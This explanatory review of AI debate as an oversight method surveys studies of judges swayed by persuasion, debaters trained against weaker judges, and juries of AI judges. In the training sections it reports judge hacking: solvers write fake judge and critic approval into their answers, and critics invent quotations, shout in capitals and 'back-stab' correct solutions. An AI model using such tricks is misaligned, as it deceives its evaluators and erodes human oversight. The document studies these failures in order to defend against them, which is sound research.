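The verdicts of the AI models in the bottom row also determined which debates people saw. The researchers compared each model's verdict on an altered debate with its verdict on the plain one, and kept the altered debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The bottom row therefore can't show how easily AI judges are swayed in general, because the table excludes every debate that moved any of them the other way.

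People took no part in selecting the speeches, so the result for them isn't circular. Still, the 8.6-point effect comes from speeches that had already swayed at least one judge. An ordinary speech full of jargon would probably have a smaller effect, and a debater that could test thousands of speeches on people might achieve a larger one. The selection may also have favoured better-argued speeches, although both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30 for debate quality.

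### Did the judges notice?

People said they noticed biased debating in 55% of the altered debates, but also in 49% of the plain ones. Only 30% could name the side that used the technique, and 11% could name the technique itself. Those who correctly named the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no better at identifying the false side, because the honest side used the techniques about as often. A judge who marked down the side using them therefore penalised the honest side about half the time.

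The most confident judges were right less than half the time. Knowing the technique beforehand had no effect on how often people sided with the debater who used it.

The study also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The effect of speaking order can't be separated from story difficulty, because the honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across the stories. The result therefore doesn't clearly contradict the second-speaker advantage in the experiment on debaters' own beliefs, although it appears to point the other way.

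In one of them, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The culprit's pointed heels have left marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 85% of the time (29 of 34), compared with 25% (4 of 16) for those who cited other things, often the colonel's opportunity. This resembles a buyer judging a whole offer by one part of it, although the reasons people give afterwards may not be what decided their verdict.

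### Debates that correct wrong beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead measures whether reading a debate improves the answer a judge has already given. Its 100 questions concern ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One is whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported research. About half the judges started with the right general view of the topic and half with the wrong one. They answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The study analyses 507 human judgments.

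| People's accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first row and the two voting rows are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The others aren't.

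The comparison with consultancy is not decisive. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, and with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group, the difference in final accuracy could be chance. Pooling the debate group with the people who read a debate before discussing it in a group gives better evidence. Together, these judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Accuracy was 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, so confidence was informative here, unlike in the detective debates.

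The AI judges were a mixed group, all released in 2024 or 2025:

| AI judge | Before | After | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models already knew the facts, so the debates could teach them little.

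The researchers also told AI judges to adopt a correct or an incorrect view of the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when it had adopted the incorrect view. GPT-5.2's accuracy with the incorrect view fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers instructed the models both to answer authentically from the assigned view and to revise it for good reasons, so some of these results may reflect how a model plays a role.

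### Panels of judges

Voting improved people's accuracy, but discussion didn't. In the discussion groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after members read the debate and was 62.2% after they discussed it. When a person instead discussed the debate with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which isn't a significant change.

Voting produced no significant gain for any AI panel, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. When these panels did not have to agree, a lone dissenter with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone dissenter with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

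Mixed panels did better, with discussion raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven whose members were different models with different assigned personas. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. None of the panels, human or AI, faced debaters trying to exploit the members' shared weaknesses.

### AI agents that shop

Experiments with AI shopping agents test the economic models more directly, because the agents choose between actual prices. The experiment closest to the price-format model is in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026). Qwen3-8B, a small AI model, chooses between two subscription contracts or buys neither. Each seller sets one of three markups and one of three formats, and the format doesn't change what the buyer pays. The first format states the rules directly, the second reorders the clauses, and the third quotes yearly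 amounts and prices per 100 units, which the buyer has to convert.

The model made the best choice 33% of the time when it had little room to reason, and 58% of the time when it had four times as much. It reached 84% when it wrote formulas for a calculator and left software to compare the results, but only 69% when it received the correct totals and compared the offers itself.

Ning then calculated the sellers' equilibrium markups and formats for each kind of buyer, using the equilibrium worst for the buyer. Both sellers added a markup of 4 against the calculator and none against the buyer with correct totals. The buyer with correct totals therefore gained more, 53.1 units on average compared with 32.9, despite being less accurate. That ranking is uncertain because it could reverse when Ning redrew the sample of contracts and solved for the equilibria again, and because no seller in the experiment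 learned or adapted.

Complexity also raised a seller's earnings when the buyer model had a calculator. When the rival used a markup of 4 and reordered clauses, a seller with the same markup earned 28.2 by reordering its own clauses, 24.0 by requiring conversions and 17.7 by stating its rules directly. The calculator worked correctly, but the model sometimes entered the wrong formulas. In one case, the formulas left out charges and gave totals of 129 and 162 for contracts that really cost 166.8 and 288, so the model bought the worse one. Ning also proves that no seller would use complexity if it cost sellers anything and a buyer always compared payments exactly.

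*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studies hidden fees in a simulated car-rental market where AI models play the customers, their assistants and six sellers. One of the charges in the twenty-clause contract is for an add-on that customers must cancel before a deadline. Customers without an assistant read at least one seller's terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. An assistant with permission to cancel raised the on-time cancellation rate to 97%, and one that only gave advice raised it to 93%. The unassisted customers had the information but failed to act on it, much like the borrower who expects to repay on time.

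The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day if sellers couldn't respond and $8.70 if they could. Sellers raised their daily rates and cut their fees. Huang and Xiao found that the amount paid by customers without assistants changed by only $0.40 on average, with an interval that includes zero, although the theory of hidden fees predicts that these customers would pay more as a result.

Other experiments study persuasion more than price formats. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) pits cues such as popularity, authority and scarcity against price in the same choice, so their influence can be expressed in money. It reports that an earlier experiment, *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), found large and predictable shifts when sellers' prices, ratings, order and wording changed. A debate experiment could use a similar trade-off to measure how much evidence it takes to offset an attractive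 style.

### The two debate studies in the models' terms

Neither debate study uses the economic models, so the following calculations are new and untested. In the price-format model, a plain argument and one full of jargon are equally hard to compare whichever side uses the jargon, so the judge should be right equally often in both cases. But in the detective debates, judges were right about 60% of the time when the correct side used the techniques and 43% when the wrong side did. So besides making the arguments harder to compare, the techniques must have attracted judges who couldn't compare them, or led judges to compare them wrongly.

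To add this attraction to the model, let h be the probability that a judge who can't compare picks the side with style x over the side with style y. If the true answer is in style x, her accuracy is

π + (1 − π)h,

and if it is in style y, her accuracy is

π + (1 − π)(1 − h).

The two add up to 1 + π. Experimenters can therefore remove the attraction by testing both arrangements:

π = accuracy with the truth in x + accuracy with the truth in y − 1.

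For the detective debates, this gives π = 0.60 + 0.43 − 1 = 0.03, with h at about 0.59. The plain debates also give 0.03. On this reading, people could hardly compare the arguments, and the technique worked as a tie-breaker. But 0.03 is probably too low, because the innocent suspects were ones many readers had blamed. If judges who couldn't compare the arguments found the culprit only 40% of the time, π would be about 0.19.

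In the study of prior beliefs, a judge who keeps her first answer unless she can compare would need a π of 0.28 for her accuracy to rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another judge with the same π who tosses a coin when she can't compare would be right 64% of the time. If only the liar then uses a technique with an h of 0.59, her accuracy falls to about 57.5%. Debate still helps her even though style changes some of her verdicts, so the two studies don't contradict each other. If both debaters used the technique, its effects might cancel out, but no debate in the detective study had two manipulated sides.

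Both values of π are averages over the styles the debaters used. Neither study estimates the comparison probability for a particular pair of formats, so we can't tell whether judges' difficulties satisfy weighted regularity. The filter in the detective study makes this harder, since it tended to discard techniques that confused the AI models without attracting them.

### Measuring comparison probabilities

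An experimenter could estimate these probabilities by writing the same arguments in, say, four formats: numbered steps, continuous prose, technical vocabulary, and questions with answers. Separate readers would list the claims in each version to check that the content hadn't changed. The debates would pair each format with itself and with every other format, and in the mixed pairs the correct answer would appear in each format equally often. The experimenter should not discard a debate because of how judges reacted to it.

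The experiment should use invented facts and two versions of the hidden source text, with each answer true in one version. A judge's leaning towards a particular answer then cancels out on average. Swapping the speaking order would likewise cancel out a preference for the first or last speaker.

Four formats make ten pairs, including each format paired with itself. About 400 verdicts per pair would estimate each π to within roughly 0.10, so the experiment needs about 4,000 verdicts, or more if the same people judge many debates. If a comparison is right with probability c, the formula gives π(2c − 1), the amount by which right comparisons outnumber wrong ones.

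The following invented figures show why the pairs matter:

| Chance of a comparison | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps against steps | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Steps against prose | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Prose against prose | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy if both debaters pick formats at random | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy if both debaters pick formats optimally | 60% | 67.5% |

These judges would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test. With Judge A, the honest debater should always write in steps and the liar always in prose. With Judge B, both should use each format half the time. The experimenter could let AI debaters choose their formats and check whether their choices match the predictions from the measured probabilities.

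## What do debaters learn when they are trained against a weaker judge?

Nobody trained the AI debaters in the previous section's two debate studies to win. The economic models assume sellers already know which formats and terms earn the most, but an AI debater has to find out what works on its judge, and training could teach it that. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the reward is the judge's approval, the model learns whatever wins approval. It may learn to solve the problem, or it may learn judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right.

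*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after earlier attempts had failed. But the study used assigned-side debate, which can't show whether training leads a model to give better answers. Two teams tested this in 2026 by letting the model choose its own answer.

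### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

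One model played both solver and critic. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic read it and wrote a critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. For example, if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Because the rewards always add up to 1, the game is effectively zero-sum. Kenton and colleagues knew the correct answers, but used them only to measure results and to train one model for comparison.

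| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth, but that is only two percentage points, and the last row comes from a single run. The difference after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the correlation lasted much longer. A developer who has no correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that doesn't require stopping training at the right moment is valuable.

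The solver without a critic learned crude tricks, such as declaring problems flawed and writing remarks into its solution as if they came from the judge or a critic. These fake remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. It then added comments from an imaginary critic who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the wrong answer.

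The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training. Since the judge never changed, the new style of solution must have caused this. In Spiegler's model, the buyer looks at a fixed number of services whatever the bank does, whereas here the solver's writing seems to have reduced how much the judge checked.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies, and both did worse than training without a critic. In one, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to write short numbered steps. Its accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell further. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the formatting rules took effort away from the mathematics. So prescribing a format that is easy to check doesn't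 guarantee better verdicts, even though a universally comparable format solves the problem in Piccione and Spiegler's model.

### Critics without a word limit

All these results with a critic come from runs that limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues introduced the limit because debate had failed without it in preliminary runs. Critiques grew much longer during training, and the critic soon won on almost all problems. They attribute this to the judge's preference for long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Neither account gives figures for these runs.

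The critic has an advantage even before it learns any tricks, because it can adapt its attack to the solution it sees, while the solver has to write something that will withstand any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some benefit in this, since it forces the solver to be very convincing. They also keep only the solver's first answer after training. They accept a critic that lies as long as its lies make the solver's answers better.

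With the word limit, the critic mostly stayed useful. In one debate, the solver minimized an expression by assuming that a sum could take a value it can never reach. The critic pointed this out in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked and agreed. In another, the solution was correct, but the critic claimed that its treatment of a special case contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

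The critic still tried to win by other means. It used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject solutions because of some "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw." It quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real. With 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, as its instructions required, but by the end it rarely did. Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it for every rejection.

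A word limit doesn't stop debaters from telling short lies. Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with a weakened judge that had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first. The critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy recovered to nearly the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply, although its replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

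The limit also has a drawback, since a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. Their positive result is therefore evidence for debate with a restriction that they added after seeing how the critic cheated. Developers working on tasks without correct answers might not notice that they need such a restriction.

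Rewarding the critic for the truth doesn't easily solve the problem either. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the correct answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or too hard to change.

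### Better answers and worse verdicts

*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a different outcome. The solver became more accurate even as the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Similar to a US school competition, the AIME | The two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection |
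| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, probably over 500 words |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then levelled off | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Held up much longer than without a critic | Fell, faster with the weaker judge |

With the Llama judge, both versions of debate produced more accurate solvers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. With the stronger Qwen judge, which could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, the methods hardly differed. Wells and colleagues call the results "signs of life." Each method had only one run, and they had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic.

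Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example by saying that it fell short of a complete proof. In the longer version of the debate, the solver could reply to the first critique, but the critic had the last word. The critic learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, which gave the solver nothing to rebut, and then attack it in the final turn. Wells and colleagues call this a back-stab. They blame the rules of their game, which reward the critic for every rejection and let it speak last. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

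Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to the problems they used. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens because it could already solve most of its problems. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both the solver and the critic still had much to learn. But the longer critiques may matter more, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also hacked its judge on the harder problems when it had no word limit.

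The price-format model helps to explain how answers can improve while verdicts get worse. The following calculation is new and untested. Let π be the probability that the judge can tell whether a solution is right, and a the probability that she accepts it when she can't tell. She accepts a correct solution with probability

π + (1 − π)a,

and a wrong one with probability

(1 − π)a.

The difference is π, whatever the value of a. Suppose π is 0.2 and 80% of the solutions are correct:

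| | Judge inclined to accept (a = 0.9) | Judge inclined to reject (a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct solution | 92% | 24% |
| Accepts a wrong solution | 72% | 4% |
| Judge's accuracy | 79% | 38% |

If the critic's harsh language sways the judge only when she can't tell whether an answer is right, it can halve her accuracy without changing how much the solver gains by being right. Wells and colleagues' training method fits this explanation because it compares eight attempts at each problem with one another, so low rewards for all eight do no harm as long as the correct attempts score higher than the incorrect ones.

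A judge accepts correct solutions with a probability of at least π. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit, by contrast, if the critic won almost every time while many solutions were still correct, π must have been close to zero. The solver then had almost nothing to gain from being right, which would explain why its accuracy collapsed. On this reading, the long critiques also swayed the judge on solutions she could otherwise have assessed correctly.

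### Training against the judge alone

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether the speed and extent of judge hacking depend on the judge's own ability or on how much more able it is than the model being trained. The experiment has no critic. The paper is a single-author preprint. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments, calculated the statistics and wrote the manuscript, while Wang designed the study and checked the results.

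Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judges had up to 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without writing out any reasoning. For the smaller model, four of the judges gave these results over 150 training steps:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
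| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Training the smaller model on correct answers left its accuracy almost unchanged, so the judges can't be the only reason for the lack of improvement, though they do seem to have caused the steep falls. The larger model gained about five points when trained on correct answers but showed no clear benefit from training with any judge.

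Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong answers in the end. The results on how quickly models fool judges are inconclusive. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the model fooled the judge with the larger lead 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the idea that the lead determines the speed. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it could solve the problems about as well as the model, so the study provides little evidence about the situation in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

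### A taste for length, or a way to hide?

The economic models predict that the false side will favour styles that are hard to compare. A critic is on the false side only when the solution is correct. If critics used length to prevent comparison, they would write long critiques of correct solutions and short, clear critiques of wrong ones, because they want the judge to see the error. If the judge simply likes long texts, critics have a reason to write at length in both cases.

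A judge preference for length better fits the runs without a word limit. The critic won on almost every problem in those runs, which Kenton and colleagues attribute to this preference. But the evidence is indirect, because they don't report the length of critiques separately for correct and wrong solutions. They could check this by comparing the lengths of the two groups of critiques from their preliminary runs.

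Another result from Kenton and colleagues also suggests that models learn general weaknesses of the judge. When they trained models on a fifth of the problems, the skill of pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that the judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A debater could exploit a judge's preference for length or confident language on any topic, but a way of hiding a particular falsehood might not work on other topics.

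Not every judge is more easily fooled by longer answers, however. In the one pairing for which Wang reports length, wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and those that didn't averaged 183. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so they had little room to get longer.

Some of Wang's examples look like an argument with a single broken step. In one, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest of three Qwen judges accepted the answer. This would fit the prediction that liars concentrate their falsehoods, but it may just be a small model's slip. In samples of 40 accepted wrong answers per judge, arithmetic slips were about as common with that judge (9) as with the two weaker ones (10 and 12). If training had taught the model to place slips where the judge would miss them, one might expect more slips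 with the weaker judges.

### Why training may not reach an equilibrium

The economic predictions describe debaters in equilibrium, but training changes both debaters gradually, and each change alters what works best for the other. In the earlier case of two incomparable formats, the judge is right 75% of the time in equilibrium. If both debaters use the same format, the judge is always right, so the liar switches to the other format and the judge's accuracy drops to 50%. The honest debater follows, and the liar switches back. If training stops during this cycle, the judge's accuracy could be 100% or 50% instead of the equilibrium 75%.

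Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles. The solver's average win rate can stay constant while both sides keep changing, so they tested solvers and critics from nearby stages of training against one another. The critic appeared to stop improving after about 25% of the training steps and the solver after about 40%, with no clear sign of cycling. This suggests that the run had settled down, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy, because the test included only strategies the model had already learned.

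A model can also miss a profitable strategy by never trying it. Wells and colleagues think the rules of the game determine which equilibria are possible, while the model's starting behavior affects which one it reaches. Tests by Kenton and colleagues, who deliberately gave models bad instructions, give some support to both ideas. When they told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, training overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But when they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic was still inventing errors late in training because the judge kept believing them.

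The critic may not need training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and selecting those that did best with the judge. Without a critic, stronger selection made the answers more persuasive and less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, and optimising the critic as well brought no statistically significant gain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that didn't learn along with the solver gave no improvement over having none. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the two must train together, but ten questions and a few preliminary runs are too little evidence to decide whether this is true.

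## Are stronger judges, suspicious judges or panels exploited less?

If training teaches debaters to exploit a judge, developers could try to make exploitation harder by choosing a more capable judge, telling the judge to distrust arguments that are hard to follow, or letting several judges vote. The calculations for judges in this section are new, untested derivations from the price-format model.

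### Stronger judges

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares eight AI judges: four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. One test used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which the worse answer is often written to look attractive. The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the verdict changed, and added harmless padding to see whether length swayed the judge.

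Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, changed 32% of its verdicts when the order changed, while the MiniMax judges changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. On the padding test, the measured bias towards length was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Among all eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts, but all of them showed some bias.

A newer or larger model wasn't always a better judge, either. M2.7, the newest MiniMax release, had the highest rate of changed verdicts in its family. The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (67.8% against 46.3%), but slightly less accurate on another test set, PandaLM (76.9% against 77.9%). No judge came first on all four test sets, so a developer would have to test a judge on the kind of question it will decide.

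In the price-format model, a judge who can compare two answers gives the same verdict in either order, so a verdict that changes with the order means the judge couldn't compare them. M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar, so its average comparison probability there was at most about 0.85.

The true figure may be much lower, because a judge that can't compare two answers may still prefer the same attractive one in both orders. Qwen3-1.7B seems to have done this. If it was right half the time on the pairs where order changed its verdict, it was right only about 45% of the time on the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, which is slightly worse than chance.

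Even strong judges become less consistent when the answers are close in quality. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges six answers to each question. Inconsistency roughly tripled when all six came from the same model rather than from models of very different ability. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these difficult cases. People were inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks. Debates may resemble the difficult cases, because a skilled liar makes a false argument look about as good as the true one.

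Feng and colleagues also looked for contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge in the star graph could easily produce one. Suppose B is in plain language, while A and C use different technical vocabularies. The judge correctly ranks A above B and B above C, but she can't compare A with C, so she may pick C because she likes its style. Such contradictions might help experimenters find out which formats a judge can't compare.

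Having the judge write its own criteria before comparing the answers reduced inconsistency between the two answer orders by 16.1%. The criteria may work a little like a common format, because the judge has to describe both answers in the same terms.

A judge can also be too weak for debate to help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a capability threshold. For example, Gemini 3 Flash was above that threshold when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro.

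### Suspicious judges

In the star graph with q = 0.5, where the honest debater argues plainly and the liar argues technically, a judge who picks a side at random when she can't compare their arguments is right 75% of the time.

Suppose she instead picks the plain argument whenever she can't compare the two. A technical lie now always loses. A plain lie also loses, because both arguments are then in the same style and she can compare them. Her accuracy rises to 100%.

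But suspicion works only if the honest debater can put the truth plainly, and some true answers may need technical language. When they do, and the judge is not suspicious, each debater picks one of the four technical vocabularies at random. Their choices match a quarter of the time, and the judge is right 62.5% of the time. If she is suspicious, the liar does better by answering in plain language. She then compares the arguments half the time and picks the lie the other half, so her accuracy falls to 50%.

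Let m be the share of true answers that need technical language. Suspicion changes her accuracy by

25(1 − m) − 12.5m

percentage points. This is positive only if m is below two thirds.

A less suspicious judge avoids the loss. If she picks the plain argument 75% of the time when she can't compare the two, the liar gains nothing by switching to plain language against a truthful argument in technical language. She is right 62.5% of the time whichever style the liar uses.

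| When she can't compare, the judge | Tosses a coin | Picks the plain argument 75% of the time | Always picks the plain argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every truth can be put plainly | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Every truth needs technical language | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50% |
| One third of truths need it | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Two thirds of truths need it | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

In this example, a mildly suspicious judge never does worse than a coin toss. If the liar knows which truths need technical language, and fewer than half of them do, a judge who always picks the plain argument does even better.

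A judge might instead try to learn from past debates which style liars prefer. This fails when both sides mix styles in the same proportions. In the star graph with q = 0.1, for example, each side uses plain language one time in seven. On average, out of 49 debates, the true argument is plain and the false one technical in 6, and the reverse is true in another 6. A judge who sees one plain and one technical argument therefore has only a 50–50 chance of picking the true one based on style.

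Style was similarly uninformative in the detective debates, where both sides used the persuasive techniques about equally often.

Suspicion can still help in such a case if the judge announces it in advance. Once the honest debater knows that the judge will favour plain language, it can always use that style. The liar then loses whichever style it picks, even at q = 0.1. The rule works because it changes what the debaters do, although style was uninformative before.

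All of this assumes that the judge can always compare two plain arguments. If she can do so only with probability c, the liar will copy the plain style and her accuracy will be

½(1 + c).

When both sides argued plainly in the detective debates, favouring the plain side could not have helped people. They were right only 51% of the time, which suggests that c was low.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another page of its research agenda, notes that people can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and confidence. It asks whether AI models give similar signals, possibly ones that researchers could detect inside the model. A debater can learn to copy an honest tone, so internal signals might be more useful if they are harder to fake.

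### Panels of judges

Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots. He proposes a jury of people as a partial remedy. Juries help when the jurors' errors are fairly uncorrelated, but if jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the errors worse.

Suppose each juror is right 70% of the time on four fifths of topics and 20% of the time on the rest, or 60% overall. Seven jurors vote independently on each topic.

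| | One juror | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topics | 70% | 87% |
| Topics where they share a blind spot | 20% | 3% |
| All topics, chosen at random | 60% | 71% |

The jury does better than one juror if the topics are random. But if the liar can steer every debate to the jurors' shared blind spot, the jury is almost always wrong.

Voudouris also wrote *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, *Judge hacking* predicts that larger panels won't help when members share a bias. It also argues that a jury should withstand the worst claims a debater can steer it to, which an average over ordinary questions doesn't measure.

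The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* similarly distinguishes random noise from systematic errors in people's answers. A procedure that consults people can overcome the noise by asking enough times, but it also has to cope with the systematic errors.

### How correlated are AI judges' errors?

Yang and colleagues audited how far AI judges meet Voudouris's condition. In the simplest jury, the same model votes several times, with some randomness in its answers. An error correlation of 0 means the votes go wrong independently, and 1 means they all go wrong together. On LLMBar, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for juries of one Qwen3 model and 0.664 to 0.706 for juries of one MiniMax model. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

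To predict a jury's accuracy, Yang and colleagues assumed that each question has its own chance of getting a correct vote. When votes are highly correlated, this chance is close to 0 or 1 for most questions, so further votes mostly repeat the first. Their formula had a median error of less than one percentage point on both LLMBar and PandaLM, while a formula that assumed independent votes was off by about eight or nine points.

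Applied to a judge who is right 80% of the time, the formula shows how little the extra votes add:

| Error correlation | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.68 | 80.6% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Another way to see this is to count how many independent votes would be equally informative. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how much a panel's error varies, which implies that K votes with an average correlation of ρ are worth

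K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.68, five votes are worth 1.3, and even an unlimited number are worth less than 1.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of a nine-judge panel in its title. By this formula, nine votes are worth two when the average correlation is about 0.44.

Mixing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their members' errors had been independent, perhaps partly because all the members read the same prompt. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites research in which different models often gave the same wrong answer, and other work suggesting that alignment training makes models more alike.

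*SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-judge panels of its five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which needed a third as much computation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no panel that reliably beat its most accurate member, even with stronger models.

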